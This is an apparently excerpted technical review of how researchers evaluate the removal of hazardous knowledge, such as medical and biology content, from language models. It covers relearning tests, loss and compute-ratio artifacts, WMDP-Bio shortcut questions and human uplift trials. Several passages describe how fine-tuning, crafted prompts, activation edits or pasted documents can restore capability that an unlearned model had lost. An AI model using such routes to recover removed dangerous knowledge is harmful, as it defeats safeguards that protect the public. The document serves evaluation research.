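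Rathi and Radford's comparison most directly shows how raw loss can mislead. They fine-tuned 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical articles until each matched the unfiltered model's loss. The RMU model started with a substantially higher loss than the filtered models, so by raw loss it had forgotten the most. But a model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as the RMU model did, and one trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many.

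The unlearned model needed only 1.5 times fewer tokens to recover than the model trained with document filtering. The document filter may have left more medical text in the training data, which would make the filtered model recover faster too. Fast relearning can come from knowledge that a filter missed as well as from knowledge that unlearning suppressed.

### What an early steep fall suggests

Rathi and Radford also found that the RMU model's loss dropped steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, while the filtered models improved gradually. Probably one change had raised the RMU model's loss on many tokens at once. If every medical term has too low a logit, or the same shift has disrupted the activations on all medical text, almost every training example helps make the same correction. The filtered models had to learn medicine itself, which requires many separate changes because an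 article about kidneys teaches a model little about eyes.

But a steep fall in loss doesn't prove that the model still has the knowledge. The table gives invented losses for three models, with 2.5 nats as the loss of a model trained on everything.

| Forget tokens used | Knowledge suppressed | Knowledge lost and outputs distorted | Never taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 2 million | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
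| 13 million | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 90 million | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Both altered models start at a loss of 5.0 nats and improve quickly, because a little training corrects their outputs. The second model's loss stops falling quickly when it reaches the never-taught model's level, and from then on it has to learn the subject at the same pace as that model. Only the first model's loss falls below the never-taught model's curve.

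An early steep fall in loss therefore shows that the initial loss was exaggerated, and a fall below the never-taught model's curve is the evidence of leftover knowledge. The loss of Rathi and Radford's RMU model must have dropped below that of the filtered models, because it started higher and reached the target first. A never-taught model's loss can also drop slightly early on, as the model learns the subject's vocabulary and the format of its articles, which is another reason to plot its curve for comparison.

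### Whether the test teaches the answers

Fine-tuning a model on a subject also teaches it that subject, so a capability that appears after a relearning test may be new. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Zhili Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which predates the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about those authors. Its accuracy on other TOFU questions rose significantly, although it could not have known the answers and the training questions shouldn't have revealed them. Feng and colleagues conclude that the benchmark contains patterns that help a model guess. If an unlearned model had improved in the same way, researchers might have concluded that it had retained the facts.

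Prompts can add information too. Some tests search for a string of tokens that makes an unlearned model answer correctly. Feng and colleagues calculate that 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits:

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500.$$

Each answer on a four-choice test takes 2 bits to encode, so the answers to 55% of 1,300 questions take about 1,430 bits. The prompt could in principle contain all the answers the model got right. But its capacity is only an upper limit on what it contains, and researchers had fitted it to fewer than ten questions, so it is unlikely to have contained answers to the rest. It may instead have made the model better at multiple-choice tests.

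The apparent recovery also depends on how researchers score the answers. When Feng and colleagues took the most likely letter from A to D as the model's answer, fine-tuning brought unlearned models back to about their original accuracy on a test of hazardous biology. When they compared the probabilities of the full answer texts instead, the recovery was much weaker, particularly after negative preference optimization. Some of the recovered accuracy may therefore come from the ability to pick a letter rather than from knowledge of biology.

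The objection is strongest against recovery figures reported without a control, meaning a model that was never taught the capability and receives the same fine-tuning. Anything the fine-tuning teaches should help both models, so only the altered model's extra improvement is evidence of leftover knowledge. Kaleem's relearning test and the comparisons with filtered models both have this control.

Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers state an "injection budget", the amount of information a test may add. In one result they cite, an RMU model's score on the biology test rose from 29.9% to 62.4% after fine-tuning on only five examples from the retain set, nearly matching the original model's 64.4%. The model could not have learned the answers to hundreds of questions from five examples. A model could have learned a great deal from the 13 million biology tokens in Shilov and colleagues'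 test, so the RMU model's recovery there is informative only because the filtered models needed 85 to 92 million.

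## Loss, equivalent compute and task scores

A rise in loss, measured in nats, is hard to judge by itself, so researchers often convert it into training compute or test the model on exams and other tasks. Compute figures are calculated directly from the loss, so any artifact in the loss carries over and usually looks bigger. Task scores are closer to what a user would experience, but they have their own artifacts.

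### Converting loss into training compute

As developers train ordinary models with more compute, the loss falls along a curve close to a power law:

$$\ell = \alpha\, C^{-\beta}.$$

Here $C$ is the training compute, and researchers fit the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to unaltered baseline models. Solving for $C$ gives the compute at which a baseline would have a given loss. If the baseline ends at a loss of $\ell_0$ and the altered model at $\ell_1$, the compute ratio is

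$$\frac{C_1}{C_0} = \left(\frac{\ell_0}{\ell_1}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The power $1/\beta$ is large because $\beta$ is small. If $\beta$ is 0.05, for example, the power is 20, so halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute. Suppose the baseline has a loss of 3.0 nats. An altered model retains the same knowledge, but its distorted outputs add 0.2 nats. The compute ratio is then $(3.0/3.2)^{20} = 0.275$, so a 7% rise in loss looks like losing 72% of the training compute.

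| Spurious rise on a loss of 3.0 | Apparent compute lost, $\beta = 0.05$ | Apparent compute lost, $\beta = 0.10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 nats | 28% | 15% |
| 0.1 nats | 48% | 28% |
| 0.2 nats | 72% | 48% |
| 0.5 nats | 95% | 79% |
| 1.0 nats | 99.7% | 94% |

The conversion never changes which of two models looks worse on the same text, only how large the difference seems.

For large differences in loss, the compute ratio also depends on the shape of the curve. The formula lets the loss fall towards zero, but the entropy of real text sets a floor on it. If that floor were 2.0 nats and the curve had the same slope at 3.0 nats, a model with a loss of 4.0 nats would have a compute ratio of 1.0%, compared with 0.3% without the floor.

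### Biology penalties of 95% to 99%

For their Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues fitted the curve to four ordinary models of 34 to 254 million parameters, each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. They report a compute penalty, which is one minus the compute ratio.

| Removal method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and earth science | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
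| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative penalties arise because the filtered models spent the same total compute on more general text.

The three biology penalties look similar but correspond to 5%, 4% and 1% of the baseline's compute. The masked model's equivalent compute is a quarter of the strictly filtered model's. With an exponent of 0.05, a fourfold difference in compute corresponds to a 7% difference in loss, or about 0.25 nats on a loss of 3.5. Suppression that the fitted logit bias did not correct could cause a difference of that size.

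The 99% figure also lies outside the range of the fitted models. When training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so the smallest model, with 34 million parameters, used about 1.8% of the largest model's compute. A ratio of 1% requires extending the curve below that model.

Shilov and colleagues also measured the masked model before deleting its forget weights. It already had a biology penalty of 85%, because the method had let few of its weights learn from biology articles. Deletion then reduced its equivalent compute from 15% to 1% of the baseline's, and this further fall could reflect both missing knowledge and disruption from the deletion. A variant that let biology text update more of the shared weights had a penalty of 30% before deletion and 88% afterwards.

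### Compute ratios within one training run

Roland and colleagues compare an altered model with earlier stages of a single baseline run instead of with smaller models. They measure the baseline's loss on each subject about 100 times during training and fit

$$L(s) = A\,(s+s_0)^{-\alpha},$$

where $s$ is the training step. Inverting this curve gives the step at which the baseline had the altered model's loss. They then divide by the step that the same curve gives for the baseline's own final loss, so that consistent errors in the fit tend to cancel.

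On the children's stories, this gave the following ratios for the removed topics.

| Removal method | Compute ratio | After brief fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Deleting a module | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Leaving out a separately trained adapter | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.84 | 0.98 |

We can't compare these ratios directly with the 1% to 5% for biology. The subjects differ, and so do the stages of training. The altered model has completed the final stage, when a falling learning rate usually lowers the loss quickly, but a baseline partway through its run has not reached it. The altered model therefore matches the baseline at a later step, and its ratio is probably higher than it would be against short but complete runs.

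A ratio in this range can also come from a tiny difference in loss. With an exponent of 0.05, a ratio of 0.77 means the loss is 1.3% above the baseline's, or 0.04 nats if the baseline loss is 3.0.

A comparison by Roland and colleagues shows that the ratio can easily fall when nothing has been removed. They trained two ordinary 200-million-parameter models on all the data, changing only how the software combined small batches into each weight update. Measured against the better model, the other had a ratio of 0.95 on general text and 0.76 on the specialised subjects. A model with removable modules, trained with the less effective procedure, had a ratio of 0.75 on subjects whose module was on and 0.70 on those whose module was off. With the better procedure, the ratios were 1.11 and 0.69. Each figure comes from one training run, but a ratio of 0.7 evidently means little without a baseline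 trained by the same procedure.

### Filtering medical tokens

Rathi and Radford reported the largest slowdown, after training models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. At each size they compared an unfiltered model with models trained using document filtering, loss masking and token removal.

To filter single tokens, they first had to label them:

1. They took a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into thousands of features, and used Claude models to describe the features and select the medical ones. About 600 remained after quality checks.
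2. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered whole phrases such as "insert the catheter".
3. They trained a small classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens and used it to filter the training data.

The classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, since a word like "virus" may refer to medicine or to computer security. Its error rate on the labels was about 11%. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of its decisions, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective.

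The share of tokens filtered ranged from 3% to 50% in experiments with 521-million-parameter models. For the same rise in medical loss, token filtering harmed the models' performance on biology less than document filtering did.

For the largest models, token removal caused a slowdown of over 7,000-fold on medical text, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. A 7,000-fold slowdown means that an unfiltered model would reach the filtered model's medical loss with one seven-thousandth of the compute. But compute increases only about 900-fold from the smallest model in the series (61 million parameters) to the largest (1.8 billion). The matching unfiltered model would have about 22 million parameters, so the 7,000-fold figure appears to depend on extrapolating the unfiltered models' loss curve below the smallest model.

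The slowdown is also very sensitive to artifacts in the loss. With an exponent of 0.05 and a baseline loss of 2.5 nats, a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a loss of about 3.9 nats. If 0.2 nats of that were spurious, the real slowdown would be about 2,400-fold, and if a full nat were spurious, it would be about 18-fold.

Artifacts are plausible here because both kinds of token filtering keep medical words from being training targets, which tends to suppress their logits. A model trained with token removal is also trained on placeholders in place of medical words, but the test articles contain the real words. The test also mostly measures loss on the kind of token that the filter excludes. Rathi and Radford call loss "a useful proxy metric" but add that it is "somewhat 'privileged' by loss masking", which acts directly on the training signal from the filtered tokens.

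They also report that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. If the filtered models follow a power law with a smaller exponent $\beta'$, the slowdown grows in proportion to

$$C^{\,1-\beta'/\beta}.$$

This growth can't come from an artifact that raised the loss by the same percentage at every size, because that would give a constant slowdown. An artifact that added a fixed number of nats could explain some of it, because the same addition is a larger fraction of the loss as the baseline falls. With an exponent of 0.05, adding 0.5 nats to a baseline loss of 4.0 looks like an 11-fold slowdown. With 900 times more compute, the baseline loss would fall to about 2.85, and the same addition would look like a 25-fold slowdown.

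### Medical exams and free answers

Rathi and Radford also tested their 1.8-billion-parameter models on tasks. They first fine-tuned the models on 122,000 general questions, mostly reading comprehension and school science, to teach them the multiple-choice format. Accuracy on held-out questions of the same kinds rose from 23% to 66%.

The filtered models scored near chance on MedMCQA, which uses questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and on MedQA-USMLE, which uses clinical questions in the style of the US licensing exam. Scores on non-medical science and other subjects did not noticeably fall, although token filtering slightly lowered biology scores.

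A cloze test gave similar results. Its prompt contains the question but not the list of options. The researchers computed the loss on each answer's text separately and took the answer with the lowest loss as the model's choice. They ran this test on the models before the question training, so difficulty with answer letters can't explain the low scores.

To test free-form answers, the researchers trained the models to chat, asked them common health questions from web searches and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the responses. The paper gives two sets of numbers for token filtering. The answers were 10 times less correct and 4 times less relevant and coherent according to the text, but the figure caption has correctness falling by up to 20 times, and relevance and coherence by 3 times. The filtered models followed general instructions about as well as the unfiltered one.

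Part of the fall in correctness probably comes from incoherence. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria and then kept repeating the word "bacteria". If the scores are shares of answers and an incoherent answer never counts as correct, then correctness among the coherent answers fell 2.5-fold by the numbers in the text and nearly 7-fold by those in the caption.

The task scores show that filtering made the models worse at medicine and, like loss, they mostly show a stronger effect from token filtering than from document filtering. But they can't establish a 7,000-fold slowdown, because a score near chance is compatible with both a 30-fold and a 7,000-fold slowdown. Even a 30-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model of about 330 million parameters, and Rathi and Radford found their smaller unfiltered models too weak to be useful on the exams.

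### Shortcuts in a test of hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues used larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens, and judged them mainly by question answering. Their unfiltered model correctly answered about half of the 1,273 questions in WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP benchmark. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%.

Much of the test can be answered without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues also showed three other language models the answer options without the questions, and the models scored 50% to 55%. All three were right on 405 questions, whereas three independent random guessers would all be right on about 20. O'Brien and colleagues treat these 405 as shortcut questions and the remaining 868 as a more robust test.

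| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

Both filtered models did worse on the whole test than the longest-answer rule, so a score of 40% is not evidence that they know hazardous biology. The strong filter lowered accuracy by 13 points on all questions and by 8.5 points on the robust ones, which is 46% and 47% of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing on each set. The shortcuts therefore inflated the scores but barely changed the proportion that appeared to be lost. They did change which filter looked better, but the difference between the filters on the robust questions is within sampling error.

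The filtered models stayed above 25% on the robust questions but fell to chance on a cloze version with 1,076 questions. The test format also affects how filtering compares with circuit breaking. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering lowered cloze scores more, while circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores more.

Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions doesn't seem to explain the effect of filtering. When the researchers fine-tuned two of the models on nearly 99,000 filtered multiple-choice documents, accuracy on the robust questions rose by 2.1 points for the unfiltered model and 2.0 for the weakly filtered one. The gap between them stayed at just under 10 points.

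Other results show that multiple-choice scores can rise without the model gaining the relevant facts. Training the filtered models on deliberately false biology often raised their scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this text made the models better at using shortcuts in biology questions. In another experiment, they optimised changes to the models' activations to make them answer 32 held-out questions correctly. This worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but not on cloze questions, which again suggests the models had learned a general method for answering multiple-choice questions.

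A model can also score low when the information it needs is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, asking for questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract at hand. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, but filtered models with circuit breaking added failed even then.

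### Answer letters and incoherent text

Cloze tests avoid answer letters but still depend on token probabilities. To keep long answers from always losing, O'Brien and colleagues compare the average log-probability per token:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i.$$

Suppose the right answer has an average log-probability of −2.0 over four tokens, two of which are technical terms, and a wrong answer with no technical terms averages −3.0. If suppression adds 4 nats of loss to each technical term, the right answer falls to −4.0 and the model chooses the wrong one. If both answers had two technical terms, they would fall equally and the model would still choose the right one. Cloze accuracy is therefore less sensitive than raw loss to a suppressed vocabulary, but suppression can still lower it.

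In ordinary multiple-choice tests, a preference for one letter can hide knowledge in much the same way. Suppose a model always gives the right letter a logit of 2 and the other three a logit of 0, so it answers every question correctly. If an intervention adds 3 to the logit of "A", the model always answers "A" and its accuracy falls to about 25%. Subtracting 3 from that logit restores the correct answers. A researcher who doesn't know the size of the preference can ask each question four times, rotating the options so that each one appears under every letter, and add up the logits for each option. The extra 3 is then added once to each option's total, so the right answer has the highest total.

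An altered model can also choose the right letter without being able to explain or use the answer. A small 2026 experiment used unlearned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Deleting one direction from the activations raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 28% to 54% for a model treated with RMU, and from 34% to 58% for one treated with a variant of RMU. The original model scored 73%. The experimenter then read the text the two unlearned models generated for questions whose answers had changed from wrong to right.

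| Model and questions | Reasoning supports the answer | Right letter without support | Contradictory or incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, newly correct | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| RMU, correct throughout | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| RMU variant, newly correct | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| RMU variant, correct throughout | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers looked genuine. But even answers that had been correct all along looked genuine only 60% to 63% of the time, so many of the contradictions probably come from general damage to the models. About 7% of the original model's answers were contradictory. The samples were small, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

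A model treated with negative preference optimization is a more extreme case. The same kind of intervention raised its multiple-choice accuracy from 27% to 56%, but the model generated incoherent text whatever the prompt. A user could do almost nothing with it, even though much of the capability would seem to have returned, judging by the score.

### Whether loss still predicts task scores after a removal

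Roland and colleagues justify using loss by calling it "a strong predictor of downstream performance", but concede that it may not give a complete picture. Shilov and colleagues warn that loss may not reflect performance on tasks.

The defence is reasonable for ordinary models. Models trained with more compute usually have both lower loss and higher scores, so researchers can fit a curve that predicts one from the other. But this curve describes models that differ mainly in how much they have learned, and ablation and unlearning can raise the loss in ways that ordinary undertraining does not.

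Suppose accuracy on a four-option test follows this invented relation among ordinary models:

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.25 + \frac{0.75}{1+e^{5(\ell-2.5)}}.$$

A model with a loss of 2.3 nats has a predicted accuracy of 80%. If a temperature change raises its loss to 2.9 nats, the prediction falls to 34%. Its actual accuracy stays at 80%, because temperature doesn't affect which answer ranks first.

Loss can also understate how many facts a model has lost. The table compares a small ordinary model with a large model that has lost its knowledge of one subject, using invented losses for an article in which a fifth of the tokens are technical terms.

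| Model | Ordinary prose | Technical terms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, unaltered | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Large, subject removed | 2.0 | 8.0 | 3.2 |

The two models have the same average loss, so the curve predicts the same score for both. But the large model predicts ordinary prose much better and technical terms much worse. If its loss of 8.0 nats on those terms reflects missing knowledge rather than suppression, it contains less knowledge of the subject than the small model does. Compute ratios have the same problem because they also equate the altered model with an undertrained one.

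Existing results give some reason to doubt that the relation holds across removal methods. Rathi and Radford's RMU model started with a higher medical loss than their filtered models but needed less fine-tuning to regain the baseline's loss. However, this comparison measures relearning rather than task scores, and no published study appears to have tested whether a curve fitted to ordinary models also predicts the task scores of altered ones.

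Rathi and Radford's models would suit such a test because they include unfiltered and filtered versions at several sizes. The smaller models would score too close to chance on exams, so researchers could instead measure how much more probable each model makes the right cloze answer than the wrong ones. They would fit the relation between this margin and medical loss on the unfiltered models, then compare the filtered, unlearned and ablated models with that fit.

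If an altered model has a larger margin than its loss predicts, the loss probably overstates the removal. Part of the extra margin could come from reading the question better, since the altered model would be much larger than an unfiltered model with the same medical loss. Testing a never-taught model of the same size would measure that part. Researchers could then repeat the comparison after fitting a logit bias and a temperature to every model. If the altered models moved onto the curve, corrected loss would be a reasonable substitute for task scores in models too small for the exams.

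## Help to human users

Developers remove dangerous knowledge from a model so that it will be less useful to someone planning harm. Uplift measures that usefulness directly. It is how much better people do a task with a model than without it, often expressed as a difference in success rates:

$$U = p_{\text{with model}} - p_{\text{without model}}.$$

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) objects that the word "uplift" implies an improvement. The difference can be negative, for example if a model's wrong advice hurts people more than its good advice helps them.

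### From a model's knowledge to a person's success

Loss, probes and exam scores measure the model alone. The uplift a user gets from the model also depends on the user's skill, what they could find elsewhere, and steps that don't involve predicting text, such as keeping cells alive.

Suppose a project needs a correct plan and successful laboratory work, and that users get the plan right half the time with only the internet and 90% of the time with a model. For a novice whose laboratory work succeeds one time in ten, the model raises overall success from 5% to 9%. For a skilled user whose laboratory work succeeds eight times in ten, it raises overall success from 40% to 72%. The same knowledge in the model therefore adds 4 percentage points for the novice and 32 for the skilled user. If the internet alone already gave the right plan 85% of the time, removing that knowledge from the model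 would lower the skilled user's success only from 72% to 68%.

Anthropic therefore compares its models with the most accessible alternative, the internet. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM aided biological threat creation* made the same comparison for GPT-4, and gave its expert participants a version that did not refuse risky questions. A trial of knowledge removal would also need such a version, because refusals could be mistaken for missing knowledge.

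### A randomised trial in a real laboratory

The largest public trial of this kind in laboratory biology comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It had five main parts:

1. **Arms.** An independent statistician randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). The models had no safety classifiers. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models.
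2. **Task.** Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were low-risk, and participants had to find their own instructions.
3. **Outcome.** Before the trial, the researchers registered their main measure, which was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.
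4. **Blinding.** Participants knew which arm they were in, but the staff who assessed their samples and analysed the data did not.
5. **Analysis.** The researchers compared success rates across all 153 people, including 25 who left early or missed too many sessions. Dropping those people could have made the two arms different in ways unrelated to the models.

Four people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five who had only the internet. The table combines the trial's effect estimates with the success rates for individual tasks from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial. A risk ratio above 1 means the group with models did better.

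| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The interval for the core tasks runs from a reduction of about three-quarters to an increase of more than two and a half times, so the trial doesn't show that the models were useless.

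Some other measures suggested a benefit. Participants with models succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without. This difference was statistically significant, but the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks. A later pooled analysis of all five tasks estimated that models would increase success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

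Low success rates made the main result imprecise. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet arm and 40% of the model arm to complete the core tasks. At the internet arm's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

### Wrong advice and missing hands-on skill

One explanation for the weak effect is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people usually gain by working in a laboratory. Consistent with this, participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak warn against relying on inexperience for security, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

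The models' own mistakes also contributed. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the participants' notebooks and conversations for the cloning task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model arm as choosing the right materials, of whom 12 later succeeded. According to the notebooks, only 29 used materials and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41%, instead of 21%.

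Choosing the materials required no laboratory skill, so better advice could have helped at that stage. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. A trial of current models might therefore find more uplift, in which case removing the capability could reduce uplift by more.

### Larger effects on screen

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that language models helped novices substantially with work done entirely on a computer. The 57 participants answered biology questions and completed coding tasks from eight benchmarks, and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without models. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds, each worked under one randomly assigned condition.

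Language models raised users' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and the ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4. On a test of practical virology questions, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without them, while experts using the internet scored 22.2%.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did with the models' help, so the novices were not getting everything the models could offer. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with access to the models never uploaded an image, and heavier use of the models did not predict success at cell culture. As METR (2026) points out, trials like these measure a model's capability and its users' skill together.

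Several other studies compare models with existing tools:

| Study | Participants | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's planning trials | Groups of 8–10 | Claude with safeguards removed plus the internet, against the internet |
| A 2025 laboratory pilot | A small group of beginners | OpenAI's o1 plus the internet, against the internet |
| A cybersecurity trial for the UK AI Security Institute | 157 people with less than expert skill | AI access in offensive security challenges |
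| A 2026 study of a pre-release model | 527 teams in three groups | The model against internet access |

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the design of the planning trials. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and an outside firm graded the plans. Zhang and colleagues report that these trials found notable uplift, but criticise them for using small groups. The laboratory pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), was too small for a statistically significant result. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes the cybersecurity trial. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes the study with 527 teams, which covered chemical, biological, radiological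 and nuclear subjects.

### A three-arm trial of removal

No published trial appears to have compared a filtered, ablated or unlearned model with its unaltered version. One could randomly assign people to three arms, all with internet access:

- no model
- the altered model
- the unaltered model

The unaltered model's uplift shows how much help there was to remove. The share that removal eliminates is

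$$\frac{p_{\text{unaltered}} - p_{\text{altered}}}{p_{\text{unaltered}} - p_{\text{no model}}}.$$

If users succeed 10% of the time with no model, 12% with the altered model and 20% with the unaltered one, removal has eliminated 80% of the uplift. The share can exceed 100% if the altered model gives confident but wrong advice that leaves users doing worse than they would with no model. Zhang and colleagues observed that plausible wrong answers often hindered users more than refusals, which users recognised and could try to get around.

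The two model arms also allow better blinding than earlier trials. Zhang and colleagues note that there is no placebo for a language model, so participants always know whether they have access to a model. But participants could use the altered and unaltered models through the same interface without knowing which they had, unless incoherent answers revealed the altered one.

To find the number of people needed per arm, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two success rates to be compared and $\bar p$ their average. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, a standard formula gives

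$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

Power is the chance of detecting a difference of the assumed size. For a fall from 20% to 10%, the two terms in the numerator are 0.99 and 0.42. The square of their sum is 1.99. Dividing this by 0.01 gives 199 people per arm, or 597 for all three arms.

| Fall in success | People per arm |
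|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | 199 |
| 17% to 5% | 106 |
| 69% to 55% | 188 |
| 6% to 3% | 749 |

The second row uses Zhang and colleagues' accuracy figures as success rates, as though each person answered one question. The third row uses the whole difference observed in cell culture, so detecting even a removal that eliminated this difference would take more than twice as many people per arm as Hong and colleagues had. On-screen tasks are easier to start with, especially because each person can answer many questions, although answers from the same person are not independent.

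The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million. METR says most of this was fixed and that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. But a separate arm for that model requires either more participants or smaller existing arms.

### Why a null result is ambiguous

A trial can show that removal reduced uplift only if the unaltered model gives measurable uplift. Suppose a developer had repeated the 2025 laboratory trial with an altered model, and 5% of its users had completed the core tasks. Users of the unaltered models succeeded at the same rate, so the result would be consistent with a perfect removal, a removal that did nothing, or tasks too difficult for advice to make much difference.

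This problem is worse with existing altered models because their unaltered versions are weak too. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model, which got only about half of WMDP-Bio right, might give novices no measurable help with laboratory work. Researchers could first find a task on which the unaltered model clearly helps, perhaps an on-screen task in a harmless subject such as ordinary medicine, and then test the altered model on it.

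Even if the unaltered model clearly gives uplift, finding no significant difference between the altered model and no model doesn't show that all the uplift has gone. In the example where success rates are 10% with no model, 12% with the altered model and 20% with the unaltered model, 199 people per arm would give a 95% interval of roughly −4 to +8 points for the altered model's uplift, so it could still give most of the original 10 points. If the altered model truly gave no uplift, it would take about 446 people per arm to rule out an uplift of 5 points or more, with 80% power and a one-sided test at the 5% level.

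A null result also applies only to the version of the model that participants used. If they cannot fine-tune it or edit its output scores, the trial tests only whether the capability is "gone" in the weakest sense. For an open model, the altered arm should also include a version that specialists have fine-tuned within a stated budget, since a malicious group could do the same.

### When the user supplies the missing knowledge

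O'Brien and colleagues found that users can give the model the removed knowledge through the prompt, for example by pasting in a paper or connecting a search tool. A trial that prevented participants from sharing documents with the model would therefore make removal look more effective than it would be in practice.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a long virology problem, participants with and without models all received the main research paper behind the problem. Those with models scored 53% on average and those without scored 58%, so the models gave no benefit. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper had already supplied what participants would otherwise have needed a model to find. If so, much of the models' value on similar tasks may come from finding knowledge that a search tool could also provide. But the evidence is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part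 of the participants' instructions, and the models sometimes refused and did not automatically receive the paper.

An expert can recognise that an answer omits an important method and paste the relevant paper into the prompt, whereas a novice may not know that the method exists. Removing the capability could therefore reduce uplift much more for novices than for experts, and a trial with only novices would not show this difference.

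Researchers could measure the effect by giving half the participants in each arm a set of relevant documents. The table shows invented success rates for such a trial.

| Arm | No documents supplied | Documents supplied |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 5% | 10% |
| Altered model | 6% | 19% |
| Unaltered model | 20% | 21% |

Removal lowers success by 14 points without the documents but by only 2 with them, because the altered model can still explain and apply what it reads. Its loss on virology papers would be the same in both cases, because that loss is measured without the documents in the prompt.
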